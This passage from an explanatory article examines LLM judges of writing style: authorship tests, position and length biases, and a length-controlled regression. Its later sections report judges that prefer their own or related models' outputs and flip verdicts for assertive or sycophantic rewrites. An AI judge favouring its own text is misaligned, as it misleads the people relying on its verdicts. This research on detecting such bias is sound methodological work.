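Jangra and colleagues then tried other prompts with Llama 3.1 8B. When they asked for the answer in a fixed format and allowed all four replies, its average score over the three settings was 28.8%. When they kept the format but allowed only "A" or "B", the average rose to 51.0%, about what guessing would give. So Llama couldn't identify the right answer, but its low scores didn't come from systematically choosing the wrong one.

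Llama's exact figures need some caution because, with the same original prompt, it scored 15.7% in the main experiment but 27.9% in the experiment on prompts. The second experiment left out 64 of the 636 cases, but that can't explain the difference. Even if Llama had got all 64 wrong in the main experiment, its score there on the rest would be only 17.5%.

The same scoring rule may also disadvantage larger judges. When the two options can't be told apart, BLEU still chooses one and is right about half the time by luck, while a judge that answers "Both" gets no credit. Some of the judges that scored below BLEU with two model outputs might have scored above it if they'd had to choose.

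### What extra samples add

Cho and colleagues checked their judge, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, on emails and essays by 19 students and on news articles by 40 journalists. In the table, "explains first" means the judge commented on each style element before giving its verdict.

| Judge or measure | Samples by the author | Student texts | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, verdict only | 1 | 76.1 | |
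| GPT-4o, explains first | 1 | 78.1 | |
| GPT-4o, explains first | 3 | 82.6 | |
| GPT-4o, explains first | 5 | 89.5 | 80.4 |
| GPT-4o mini, explains first | 5 | 68.2 | 66.8 |
| GPT-4o, rating each text separately | 5 | 55.0 | 20.0 |
| Style embeddings | 5 | 78.5 | 63.6 |
| People | 5 | 85.4 | |

Going from one sample to five raised accuracy on the student texts by about 11 points. With one sample, GPT-4o did about as well as GPT-4.1 did in Jangra and colleagues' test, which used different authors but also showed the judge only one text. Asking for an explanation added two points, about one standard error. Cho and colleagues say that listing the style elements also helped, but these results don't isolate the list's effect or show whether it helps by giving the judge a ready-made theory of style.

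Sample length also matters. Jangra and colleagues' best combination of measures, which included GPT-4.1, was right in only 53.6% of the Reddit cases with two model outputs. The reference texts in those cases averaged 38 words, which leaves very little style to recognise.

The human figure comes from three untrained people who judged 100 cases. With so few cases, the four-point gap between them and GPT-4o is too small to show that the model is better. They did not judge the news articles, which Cho and colleagues considered too long for human readers.

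### Comparing two texts or rating each one

Cho and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to rate each candidate separately for stylistic similarity, from 1 to 5. They counted its judgment as correct if the author's own text received the higher rating. GPT-4o's accuracy was 55.0% on the student texts and 20.0% on the news articles, compared with 89.5% and 80.4% when it saw both candidates together.

GPT-4o gave both texts the same rating in most pairs, and Cho and colleagues counted a tie as a failure, so the low figures don't mean that it rated the wrong text higher. But breaking ties at random wouldn't make the method reliable, because it would raise the scores to at most 77.5% and 60% even if every failure were a tie. Zheng and colleagues warned that scoring texts separately may miss small differences, and this seems especially true of style.

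A finer scale, or an average over several ratings, might separate more of the pairs. The same-author question Sawant asked the judge is coarser because it allows only yes or no. The editor could easily get a yes for both of her drafts, which wouldn't help her choose between them.

Separate ratings are still in use. *MIRROR* (Lai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used Qwen3-30B-A3B to rate personalised texts for qualities such as coherence and fluency, and to score how closely their style matched the user's own text. Such scores may be good enough to compare two methods' averages over hundreds of texts, but they're a much weaker basis for deciding which of two drafts sounds more like a given columnist.

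### The ten authors the judge identified best

GPT-4o's accuracy varied widely between authors. It was right every time for some of the journalists, but in only 58% of cases for two others. Cho and colleagues compared writing methods using only the ten students and ten journalists whom the judge identified most reliably. They report an accuracy of 96.6% for those students and 96.8% for those journalists.

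Their results for individual authors show that GPT-4o was less accurate on the ones they dropped, averaging 81.6% for the nine students and 75.0% for the 30 journalists. If an editor's columnist resembles those journalists, she should expect one verdict in four to be wrong, rather than the one in 30 or so implied by an accuracy of about 97%.

Choosing the best authors and reporting accuracy on the same cases also inflates the result. The accuracies for individual authors are all even percentages, which suggests 50 cases each. If the judge were equally good at recognising all 40 journalists, the top ten would still average about 88% by luck, even though the true accuracy was 80%. The actual 96.8% is well above that, so some of the journalists probably are easier to identify, but part of the gain would disappear on new texts by the same people.

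Cho and colleagues suspect that the judge did badly on some authors because their style varies from one text to another. Another possible explanation is that the judge favors some authors' writing regardless of the samples. If it tends to choose the more fluent text, it will score well on a fluent author and badly on a clumsy one. Keeping the ten authors with the best scores would then mean keeping those whose writing the judge already favors. Using each author's texts as the wrong answer too would show whether the judge still chooses them.

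### Topic and other giveaways

People tend to write about the same subjects, so a judge can often identify an author by subject. To measure how much this helps, Cho and colleagues ran the test for 20 of the journalists both with and without a control for vocabulary, which meant choosing a wrong candidate whose vocabulary was close to the author's. The control lowered the judge's average accuracy from 90.1% to 79.1%, roughly doubling its errors. Accuracy fell for 17 of the 20 journalists, and for one it dropped from 96% to 68%.

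The judge's prompt told it to ignore content, but that wasn't enough. Researchers give people the same instruction. *HyperStyler* (2026) shows human raters an author's samples and two texts, and tells them to judge by sentence structure, word choice and tone, but not by topic. The instruction is sensible, but only the choice of texts can ensure that topic doesn't help.

The vocabulary control may also make the test unfairly hard. If the wrong article is closer in subject to the samples than the right one, a judge that gives any weight to subject will be biased toward the wrong article. The student texts avoid this problem because both candidates answer the same prompt.

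They have a different flaw, however. One student essay that Cho and colleagues print ends with "Thanks for your time, ID # 20". GPT-4o's imitation of this student ends with "ID#: 20", which it almost certainly copied from the student's other texts. If many of the texts carry such numbers, the judge could match the numbers without considering style. Cho and colleagues don't discuss this, so it's hard to know how much it raised the score of 89.5%. Anyone who builds a test like this should first remove names, signatures and standard sign-offs.

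Copying causes a similar problem when the candidates are machine-written, since a model that copies whole phrases from an author will look like a skilled imitator. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) recommends checking imitations for overlapping content, because neither a similarity score nor an authorship test can distinguish imitating a style from reusing text almost verbatim.

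### Authors the judge already knows

Language models have become much better at telling texts apart since these tests. Apparently no one has published results for the three settings with 2026 judges, but *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested the related skill of deciding whether a person or an AI wrote a piece of prose. On a sample of 860 documents, GPT-4o was right 55% of the time, and Claude Fable 5.2, an Anthropic model from late 2026, was right 94% of the time. The earlier results for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 may therefore underestimate what a current judge can do.

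The same study gives a reason to distrust high scores from new judges. Desai and colleagues showed models a single text and asked who wrote it, with no writing samples, list of candidates or web access. Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 55% of 15,000 anonymous reviews that were written for a 2020 machine-learning conference and had never been public. It also named the account behind 69% of comments by very active Reddit users. A judge with this ability could do well in a known-answer test by recognising who wrote the samples and who wrote each candidate text, with little need to compare them.

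The test would then overestimate how well the judge will do with an unfamiliar writer. Claude Opus 5.5 named the author of 92% of stories by writers it claimed to know well, but of none of the 91 by writers it didn't know. The editor's obscure columnist is probably in the second group, while much of the material in these benchmarks has been public for decades. Cho and colleagues suspected in 2025 that Claude 3 Sonnet, one of the models whose writing they tested, had been trained on their news articles. Without samples to imitate, the model beat an earlier personalisation method in 54% of comparisons on the news articles but only 12% on the student texts.

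Desai and colleagues found that a model's own estimate of how well it knows a writer predicted whether it could name that writer. An experimenter can therefore ask the judge to rate its familiarity with each author, and report its accuracy separately for the authors it rates as unfamiliar.

### Does the same author mean the same style?

These tests assume that two texts by one person are closer in style than texts by two different people. This is often true, but a person may write very differently in an angry email and a scientific abstract. *When Writing Style Drifts* (2026) presents an authorship benchmark built around changes of genre and period. If the columnist's paragraph about the funeral is nothing like his other seven, a judge that rejects it is wrong about the author, even though it may be right about the style.

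*Theory-Grounded Evaluation Exposes the Authorship Gap in LLM Personalization* (2026) measures the gap between authors with LUAR, which works like a style embedding but groups texts by author. Texts by the same person had a similarity of 0.756, and texts by different people 0.626. These figures give a scale for judging imitations, since a good one should come close to 0.756.

The same paper compares four ways of making a model write like a given person, for 50 authors. One method clearly won under an LLM judge, with an advantage of 0.58 standard deviations, but LUAR scores showed no meaningful difference between the methods. The judge may have detected something that LUAR misses, or rewarded a quality unrelated to the author. The disagreement alone doesn't show which, so a judge needs a test with known answers before anyone relies on its ranking.

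It's best to run that test on the writers and kind of text the judge will face. *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), which studies people who edited AI drafts to sound like themselves, describes choosing a style measure this way. The researchers chose LUAR because it was the best at identifying their own participants from texts written without AI, though other measures may do better on standard benchmarks.

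For steering, the exemplars may come from many authors who share only the target quality, so a judge that recognises authors well may not recognise that quality well. A researcher interested in melancholy could hold back some melancholy passages from the exemplars and pair each with a cheerful passage by the same writer on a similar subject. The judge could not then pick out the melancholy passage by recognising its author.

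## Experiments that change order and length

Tests with a known answer measure how often a judge is right. To learn what the judge responds to, researchers change one feature of the prompt and see whether the verdict changes. The easiest feature to change is the order of the candidates, which should never affect the verdict because it carries no information about the columnist. Length is harder to deal with because, if his eight paragraphs are all short, a long draft really is less like them.

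### Showing the candidates in both orders

The editor asks the judge for a verdict with draft A first, then swaps the drafts and asks again. The order made no difference if the judge picks the same draft both times, but the verdict has reversed if it picks the same position both times. She repeats this over many pairs and counts how many reversals favor the first position and how many favor the second.

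She needs both counts because a judge that picks at random also reverses about half its verdicts. Random reversals favor each place about equally, but a judge with position bias favors one place much more than the other. She can also repeat some comparisons in the same order to measure how often the verdict changes by chance.

Zheng and colleagues ran this test in 2023 on 80 pairs of very similar answers, which they made by having GPT-3.5 answer each opening question of MT-Bench twice. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders for 52 of the pairs. It favored whichever answer came first in 24 pairs and whichever came second in four, so most of its reversals came from position bias. Claude v1 favored whichever answer came first in 60 of the 80.

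Labels can have a similar effect. When Zheng and colleagues renamed the two assistants in the prompt, Claude v1's consistency rose from 23.8% to 56.2%, and they concluded that it had partly been favoring the name "Assistant A". Song and colleagues also found that GPT-4o was biased towards particular answer symbols as a judge. The usual swap can't separate the effect of the label from the effect of order, because whichever draft comes first is also labelled A. The editor could separate them by sometimes labelling the first draft B.

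Asking the judge to be fair doesn't seem to help much. The standard prompt included instructions to avoid position bias and explain the verdict. GPT-4's consistency was 65.0% with those instructions and 62.5% without them.

The similarity of the answers matters much more. GPT-4 was consistent on 98.8% of pairs when it compared GPT-3.5's answers with those of LLaMA 13B, a much weaker model, but on only 67.5% when it compared them with Claude v1's. A simple model can explain the difference. Suppose the judge scores answer A higher than answer B by *d* before order is considered, and coming first adds *b* to either answer's score. The judge then picks A in both orders if *d* is greater than *b*, and B in both orders if *d* is less than −*b*. In between, it picks whichever answer comes first. The same bias can therefore reverse many verdicts when the answers are close in quality, but none when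 one is much better.

Consistency also depends on the kind of task. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders on 86% of the maths and coding pairs but on 42% of the writing pairs. This is a problem for a researcher who compares two steered outputs, since both are often prose from the same model answering the same request. She should measure reversals on her own pairs instead of relying on a published rate.

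### More consistency without more agreement

Zheng and colleagues repeated the test with three scored examples in the prompt.

| Judge | Scored examples | Same verdict in both orders | Favored the first answer | Favored the second answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude v1 | None | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude v1 | Three | 63.7% | 21.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | None | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | Three | 55.0% | 16.2% | 28.7% |
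| GPT-4 | None | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% |
| GPT-4 | Three | 77.5% | 10.0% | 12.5% |

In rows that total less than 100%, the remainder is replies in the wrong format. The examples made all three judges more consistent, and GPT-4's remaining reversals favored the first and second answers almost equally, as random reversals would. But the examples shifted GPT-3.5's position bias from the first answer to the second.

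GPT-4 agreed with people about as often with the examples as without them. One possible reason is that Zheng and colleagues measured consistency on pairs that were almost alike, and agreement on answers from different models, where there were fewer reversals to fix. But a judge can also become more consistent without becoming more accurate on the same pairs. If it reverses a share *r* of its verdicts, and is right in a share *a* of the rest, its accuracy averaged over both orders is

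accuracy = (1 − *r*) × *a* + *r* / 2

because exactly one of the two verdicts on a reversed pair is right. Suppose *r* falls from 35% to 22.5%, as it did for GPT-4, while accuracy stays at 75%. Then *a* must have fallen from 88% to 82%. Some pairs on which the judge used to waver would now get the same wrong verdict twice.

The formula also limits how accurate an inconsistent judge can be. A judge that reverses 35% of its verdicts can't be more than 82.5% accurate, even if all its consistent verdicts are correct. But high consistency doesn't guarantee high accuracy. A judge that always picks the longer draft will get a perfect score on the order test without reading the columnist's paragraphs.

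### Position bias in newer judges

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) compared nine ways of prompting judges or combining their verdicts, most of them meant to reduce bias, and concluded that position bias is now negligible. The five judges were models from 2024 and 2025. Soumik is an independent researcher and the paper's only author, so the results need more confirmation than a larger team's would.

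To measure each bias, Soumik built pairs of texts that deserve a tie and calculated

*b* = P(judge prefers the target) − P(judge prefers the other text)

The test for position bias used two identical texts, with the first as the target. The test for style bias used two texts with the same content, one in plain prose and the other, the target, in markdown (notation for headings, bullet points and bold type). The markdown text originally always came first, so Soumik later added the same pairs in reverse order and averaged the results.

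Position bias was at most 0.04 for every judge, while style bias ranged from 0.10 to 0.76. A judge with a style bias of 0.76 that never declares a tie would pick the markdown version 88% of the time.

| Judge | Style bias | Ties in one order | Ties after combining both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | 3% | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | 4% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | 24% | 33% |
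| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | 4% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | 4% | 21% |

The small position scores don't show that position bias has gone, because the test uses identical texts, and a judge can see that they are identical and call a tie. Zheng and colleagues found in 2023 that their judges always called a tie on identical answers, even though the same judges had strong position biases when the answers were merely similar. The small scores may therefore result from the test rather than from any improvement in the models.

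The columns on ties come from 400 real MT-Bench pairs, where Soumik recorded a tie if the verdicts in the two orders disagreed. GPT-4o's ties rose from 4% to 21%, so swapping the order changed about one verdict in six. Some of those changes will be random, but order clearly still matters for some real pairs.

*CodeJudgeBench* (2025) reports that when judges compared two pieces of code, their accuracy varied by up to 14% with the position of the correct one, although stronger judges such as Gemini 2.5 Pro were less affected. Soumik also cites JudgeSense, a 2026 benchmark by Bellibatlu in which eight of nine judges tended to answer "A" regardless of the texts. *DIAL* (2026) estimates the order effects of 21 judges, and *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) combines order swaps with different rubric wordings to measure how reliable verdicts on individual pairs are.

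The style result is more convincing, though it has limits. Soumik and a volunteer compared 30 of the style pairs and preferred markdown 57% of the time, while four of the judges preferred it on 73% to 97% of the same pairs. The two people agreed with each other on only 53% of the pairs, so neither version was clearly easier to read. The bias was much weaker on creative writing, ranging from −0.45 for GPT-4o to +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each judge made 20 comparisons there.

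A draft with bullet points is a poor match for a columnist who never uses them. Examples of his writing might stop a judge from preferring that draft, but these judges had none, so we can't tell from the results. One of the nine methods gave the judge a reference answer, but the paper's main results exclude that method.

### Handling a reversed verdict

The most cautious rule counts a win only when a candidate wins in both orders. *Dynamic Commonsense Coordination for Empathetic Response Generation* (2026) applies this rule to 500 pairs of chatbot replies, using 1,000 calls to the judge, and records all other results as ties.

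The rule works best when a tie is a reasonable answer. On Soumik's MT-Bench pairs, 24% of which people called ties, the rule raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with human judgments from 63.5% to 68.2%. On adversarial pairs from LLMBar, where one answer is always right, it lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 73.4% to 62.3%.

With one order, a judge gets about half of its reversible verdicts right by chance, and calling them all ties turns those into errors, so this fall doesn't mean that GPT-4o got worse at comparing the pairs. The loss should therefore be about *r*/2, and a loss of 11 points implies that GPT-4o reversed about 22% of its verdicts. If the editor only wants to know which of two writing methods wins more often, she can count each reversal as half a win for each draft. For a single pair of drafts, a reversal means that the judge can't reliably pick the closer one, and she should read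 both herself.

### Changing the tone of one candidate

Irrelevant features other than order can also change a pairwise verdict. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) used four Llama and Qwen models released in 2024 to judge pairs of MT-Bench answers. They then had OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite the losing answer without changing its facts, and asked the judges to compare the pair again. The rewritten answer won in about 35% of cases. When the judges rated each answer separately from 1 to 7, the preference flipped in only 9% of cases.

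Order did not cause these flips, because Tripathi and colleagues combined the results from both orders. They left GPT models out of the panel partly because those models had a strong position bias, which the researchers couldn't average out without access to the models' probabilities for each verdict.

Each rewrite made the answer more assertive, more prolix or more sycophantic. The instructions for the prolix version asked for dense, expert language, so it tested complicated wording more than length. The three kinds of rewrite flipped 35.5%, 35.2% and 34.9% of the pairwise verdicts. These rates are oddly similar for such different changes. Some of the losing answers came from weak models such as LLaMA 13B, and o3-mini's rewrites may just have made them read better. A neutral rewrite would have shown how many verdicts flip for that reason, but Tripathi and colleagues don't report one.

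Separate ratings may also look more stable than they are, because a rewrite that only ties with the other text doesn't count as a flip. A scale that produces many ties will therefore produce few flips. In another experiment, where both texts followed every instruction, the judges gave them the same rating in 85% to 93% of cases but called a tie in only 2% to 7% of direct comparisons.

Tripathi and colleagues also took answers that broke one or more formatting instructions and made them more assertive. In direct comparisons, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B often preferred these answers to ones that followed every instruction. When the models rated each answer separately, their ratings remained about as accurate as before, so the ratings weren't merely insensitive.

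This favors separate ratings for checking whether a text follows instructions, but not for recognizing a voice. Assertiveness is a distraction when the judge is checking whether an answer has three paragraphs, but if the columnist is assertive, the editor wants the judge to take that into account. Separate ratings of style also tend to produce ties, as they did in Cho and colleagues' test.

A better test for the editor would be to write a more assertive version and a more hesitant version of the same draft, and then swap the reference examples from an assertive columnist's work to a hesitant one's.

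### The order and place of the exemplars

The order of the eight paragraphs may also matter. If the funeral paragraph comes last, a judge that gives more weight to later text may rate solemn writing as more typical of the columnist. There seems to be no published test of whether the order of style examples changes a judge's verdict.

The closest evidence comes from an earlier paper with the same main title as Soumik's, *Judging the Judges* (2024), which gave judges several acceptable answers to a factual question and changed the order of the answers. The larger judges' verdicts stayed the same, while most of the smaller judges, except Mistral 7B, were more sensitive to the order. Order may matter more for style, because a judge with an answer key needs to find only one match, while a judge trying to recognise a voice has to combine evidence from all the exemplars.

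Research on other tasks suggests that the order of examples could affect a judge. A survey, *In-context Learning with Retrieved Demonstrations for Language Models* (2024), concludes that the order of worked examples in a prompt substantially affects performance. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) notes that models can give too much weight to the latest examples, and randomises their order to control for this. These findings concern older models and labelled examples, so they may not apply to a current judge reading unlabelled paragraphs.

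The editor doesn't need to try all 40,320 possible orders of the eight paragraphs. She can move the first paragraph to the end, ask again, and repeat this until each paragraph has been in each place once. That takes eight prompts, or 16 if she shows the drafts in both orders. If the verdict changes more often across these prompts than when she repeats one prompt, the order of the paragraphs affects it. If it changes whenever the funeral paragraph comes last, she knows that paragraph is responsible.

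She also has to decide whether the exemplars go before or after the drafts. *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt* (2025) studies this kind of choice for tasks such as classification and question answering by moving the same block of examples around the prompt. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) tests a judge and puts a scored example just before the text to be judged, but it varies the kind of example, not its position. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) changes the order in which a rubric describes its scores, which is a different question from where to place examples.

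An experiment by Tripathi and colleagues suggests indirectly that text before the candidates may affect the comparison more than text after them. They asked Llama 3 models to rank three responses, then replaced one and checked whether the order of the other two had changed. When the replaced response came last, the order changed in 10.5% of cases for the 8B model and 7.1% for the 70B model. When it came first, the figures were 17.0% and 13.5%. This evidence is weak because the replaced text was a competing response rather than an exemplar, and changing its position also moved the other two responses.

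The position of the exemplars could also interact with the order of the drafts. If draft A comes before draft B, A is next to the exemplars when they come first, and B is next to them when they come last. A judge that favors the draft nearest the exemplars would appear to favor the first draft in one layout and the second in the other. Testing both layouts with both orders of the drafts would reveal this, and takes four calls per pair.

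### Padding an answer

Length bias is easiest to see when someone makes a text longer without improving it. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase the items, and inserted the rephrased list before the original one. A five-item list thus grew to ten items with no new information. Claude v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded answer in 91.3% of cases, and GPT-4 did in 8.7%.

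Soumik used a milder form of padding, in which Gemini 2.5 Flash elaborated on 50 short answers without adding facts. The short versions averaged 64 words and the long ones 178. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly preferred the longer versions, with bias scores of +0.44 and +0.40, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored +0.24. GPT-4o was nearly neutral (−0.04), and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter versions (−0.12). Sixteen of the "expanded" answers turned out shorter than the originals, but Soumik scored each pair by its actual lengths.

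A longer answer may be more complete, so preferring it isn't always a mistake. Soumik therefore added 25 pairs, each containing a full answer and the same answer cut to about 40% of its length. Each of the five judges chose the full answer in at least 88% of these pairs. Claude Sonnet 4 chose it every time, even though it had slightly preferred shorter text in the padding test.

The judge's instructions can also affect its preference for length. Soumik's strongest prompt combined step-by-step reasoning with a rubric that included completeness and depth of reasoning. With this prompt and the verdicts from both orders combined, GPT-4o's length bias went from −0.04 to +0.28 and Claude's from −0.12 to +0.14. The rubric may have encouraged the judges to reward extra text, but asking for step-by-step reasoning without the rubric still raised GPT-4o's bias to +0.26.

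### Removing the effect of length with regression

Padding reveals a bias but doesn't correct the results of comparisons already run. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) developed a statistical correction for such results in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*. AlpacaEval measures how often a chatbot's answers to 805 instructions beat those of a baseline model. GPT-4 Turbo was both the judge and the baseline.

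Length strongly affected the original scores. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own ordinary answers was 50% by definition. Prompting it for concise answers lowered that rate to 22.9%, and prompting it for as much detail as possible raised it to 64.3%.

To correct for this, Dubois and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts. For model *m*, baseline *b* and instruction *x*, it predicts the probability that the judge prefers the model's answer:

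*q* = logistic[ (θₘ − θ_b) + φ × tanh(Δ / *s*) + (ψₘ − ψ_b) × γₓ ]

The logistic function turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, with 0 becoming 0.5. Each term inside the brackets raises or lowers the prediction.

- **θₘ − θ_b** is the model's general advantage over the baseline, once the other terms have accounted for length and the choice of instruction.
- **φ** is the effect of length on the verdict. Δ is the length of the model's answer minus the length of the baseline's, and *s* is the standard deviation of that difference. A positive φ means that longer answers win more often.
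- **γₓ** is the difficulty of the instruction for the baseline, and **ψₘ − ψ_b** is how much that difficulty changes the model's chances.

The tanh function levels off as its input grows, so further padding has less and less effect. If φ is 1 and the other terms are zero, an answer one standard deviation longer has a 68% chance of winning, and an answer three standard deviations longer has a 73% chance.

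The length-controlled win rate is the average prediction with the length term set to zero:

win rate = 100 × average over *x* of logistic[ (θₘ − θ_b) + (ψₘ − ψ_b) × γₓ ]

This is an estimate of how often the model would have won if its answers had been as long as the baseline's. With the correction, the concise version of GPT-4 Turbo scored 41.9% and the detailed version 51.6%, a much narrower range. The correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking of models and Chatbot Arena's rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although the increase could be due to chance (*p* = 0.07).

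The regression can't distinguish a judge's preference for long answers from cases where a model's longer answers happen to be better. Someone could exploit this by cutting a model's bad answers to a few characters. The regression would then attribute their losses to their short length and predict a high win rate at equal length. When Dubois and colleagues tried this with GPT-4's answers, the win rate was 25.9% with the correction and 3.7% without it. They added a small penalty on large values of φ, so that the regression would attribute poor results to the model before attributing them to length. This lowered the manipulated score to 12.2%, which is still far too high.

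### When length is part of the target

Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes people want to compare answers as if they were equally long. That assumption suits a general comparison of chatbots, but it may be wrong for an editor who wants a paragraph like the columnist's.

Suppose his eight paragraphs are about 80 words each, and the two drafts are 90 and 220 words. The first draft is close to his usual length, and the second is almost three times that length. If the judge chooses the 90-word draft partly because of its length, it is using the examples correctly. A correction that treats the drafts as equally long would remove a legitimate reason for that choice.

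The editor should therefore measure how far each draft is from the exemplars' length. If *E* is the typical length of an exemplar, one suitable measure is

*d* = |ln(length / *E*)|

which treats a draft of twice the usual length and a draft of half the usual length as equally far away. To find out whether the judge is matching the exemplars or just prefers short texts, she can swap in exemplars of about 220 words.

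| | Draft of 90 words | Draft of 220 words | Closer in length |
|---|---|---|---|
| *d* with 80-word exemplars | 0.12 | 1.01 | 90 words |
| *d* with 220-word exemplars | 0.89 | 0 | 220 words |

Suppose she runs this test on two judges, using many pairs of drafts with these lengths. With short exemplars, both judges choose the shorter draft 80% of the time. With long exemplars, the first judge chooses it 30% of the time and the second 78%. The first judge is responding to the exemplars' length, while the second is almost certainly applying a fixed preference for short texts, which happened to give the right answer in the original test.

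The long exemplars should be by the same columnist if possible. With another writer's work, the voice would change along with the length, and she wouldn't know which had changed the verdict.

A regression can separate the two effects if she has enough verdicts. For drafts A and B, she could fit

ln[P(A) / P(B)] = *v* + φ × ln(length of A / length of B) + κ × (*d* of B − *d* of A)

where P(A) and P(B) are the chances that the judge picks each draft. Here *v* is A's advantage for reasons other than length, φ is a general preference for longer text, and κ is a preference for text close to the exemplars' length. She wants φ to be near zero. If length is part of the target, κ should be positive. Adding terms for position and authorship would let her estimate those biases at the same time.

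This won't work if she has only the 80-word exemplars and every draft is longer than 80 words. The longer draft in each pair is then always further from the exemplars in length, and the regression can estimate only the difference between κ and φ. She also needs some drafts shorter than 80 words. Given a 30-word draft and a 90-word draft, a judge that favors short texts will pick the 30-word draft, while a judge that matches the exemplars' length will pick the 90-word draft.

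How much the exemplars vary in length also matters. If they range from 60 to 100 words, a 90-word draft is typical, and the judge shouldn't prefer an 80-word draft for its length. If they range from 40 to 300, even 220 words may be acceptable, and the typical length is a poor guide to what the columnist would write.

Sometimes the length of the reference examples isn't part of the target. The columnist may write 80 words because that is all his newspaper will print. A researcher who steers a model towards melancholy may have cut her example passages to 80 words for convenience. If the steering makes the model write longer answers, a judge that matches length will wrongly penalize them. She could have the model write to a fixed length, but that might hide some of the effects of steering. Cutting long outputs afterwards would remove their endings, where repetition and loss of coherence may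 be most obvious. A safer choice is to use melancholy passages of many lengths and check that the judge's verdict stays the same when she swaps short passages for long ones.

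## Tests of whether a judge favours its own kind of text

Suppose the judge model wrote one of the two drafts in each of 100 pairs but isn't told this, and it picks its own draft 70 times. That could be self-preference, or its drafts may have been closer to the columnist's writing in those 70 pairs. To distinguish these explanations, researchers need a measure of draft quality that doesn't come from the judge.

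*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used questions with checkable answers. Eleven open models from 2024 compared their own answers with those of seven other models on maths, general knowledge and coding. The better a model was at a task, the more often it preferred its own answers, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.82. An unbiased judge would show the same pattern, because better models give more right answers. When exactly one of the two answers to a maths question was right and Qwen 2.5 72B chose its own, it was correct 97% of the time.

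Chen and colleagues then looked only at the pairs where the judge's own answer was wrong and the other was right:

harmful self-preference = pairs where the judge picks its own wrong answer / all pairs where only the other answer is right

For Qwen 2.5 72B on maths, this was 86%. Both figures can be true of the same judge. Suppose a judge's own answer is right in 95 of 100 pairs, and it picks that answer all 95 times. In the other five pairs, it picks its own wrong answer four times. It is then right in 95 of the 99 cases where it picks its own answer, but it picks its own answer in 80% of the cases where it shouldn't.

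### Comparing the judge with people and with other judges

Most writing has no answer to check, so Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, used human votes from Chatbot Arena instead. Their measure is

bias = P(judge picks its own answer | people prefer that answer) − P(judge picks the other answer | people prefer the other answer)

A judge scores 0 if it agrees with people equally often whether they prefer its own answer or the other one, and 1 if it always picks its own. GPT-4 had the highest score of the eight models tested, all from the first generation of chatbots.

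| | GPT-4 picked its own answer | GPT-4 picked the other answer |
|---|---|---|
| People preferred GPT-4's answer | 1,852 | 108 |
| People preferred the other answer | 160 | 118 |

GPT-4 agreed with people in 1,852 of 1,960 pairs (94.5%) when they preferred GPT-4's own answer, but in only 118 of 278 (42.4%) when they didn't, a difference of 52 percentage points.

A judge with no preference for its own text can also get a high score. Suppose GPT-4's answer is truly better in 90% of pairs, and that people and the judge each pick the better answer 85% of the time, making their mistakes independently. The judge will agree with people in 84% of the pairs where they prefer GPT-4's answer. It will agree in only 42% of the rest, because people are mistaken in most of those. Its score is then 0.42, so GPT-4's 0.52 may include much less self-preference than it seems to. The totals also suggest this,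 since people preferred GPT-4's answer in 88% of these pairs and GPT-4 did in 90%.

*Beyond the Surface* (2025) replaces the human votes with verdicts from three other models, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. Model verdicts are cheaper than human votes, but the three models may share preferences that people don't have.

A better comparison keeps the text the same and changes the judge. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, did this with four families of open models from 2024: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. No judge saw its own text, so they measured a preference for relatives. Each judge compared every pair of families on 194 prompts, in both orders. A family's support is its share of wins, with half a win for each side when the two orders disagree. For family *f*,

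lift = support for *f* from the judge in family *f* − average support for *f* from the other judges

| Family | Support from its own judge | Average support from the others | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.459 | 0.084 |
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.544 | 0.076 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.421 | 0.076 |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.509 | 0.034 |

With the text held fixed, Qwen and Yi have the same lift. A more obvious test is whether the Qwen judge supports Qwen more than it supports the other families. By that measure, Qwen's bias is 0.160 and Yi's is −0.004, mostly because Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst.

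The average lift was 6.7 percentage points, and it remained when Awuni and colleagues controlled for length, measured quality and a set of human verdicts. These were poor judges, though. They reversed 55.4% of their verdicts when the order changed, and when two human annotators agreed on a verdict, the judges matched it only 57.1% of the time. A current judge could have a larger or smaller lift.

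### Replacing the judge's answer with another wrong one

A judge that gets a maths problem wrong will probably prefer its own wrong answer, but it may also prefer the same wrong answer from anyone else. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, repeated four earlier studies with a control for this. They took pairs in which the judge's own answer was the worse one, replaced it with another model's answer that was also worse than the alternative, and asked the judge again. Their measure is

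surplus = P(judge picks its own worse answer) − P(judge picks another model's worse answer)

where the better answer is the same in both comparisons.

| Judge and task | Probability of picking its own worse answer | Surplus |
|---|---|---|
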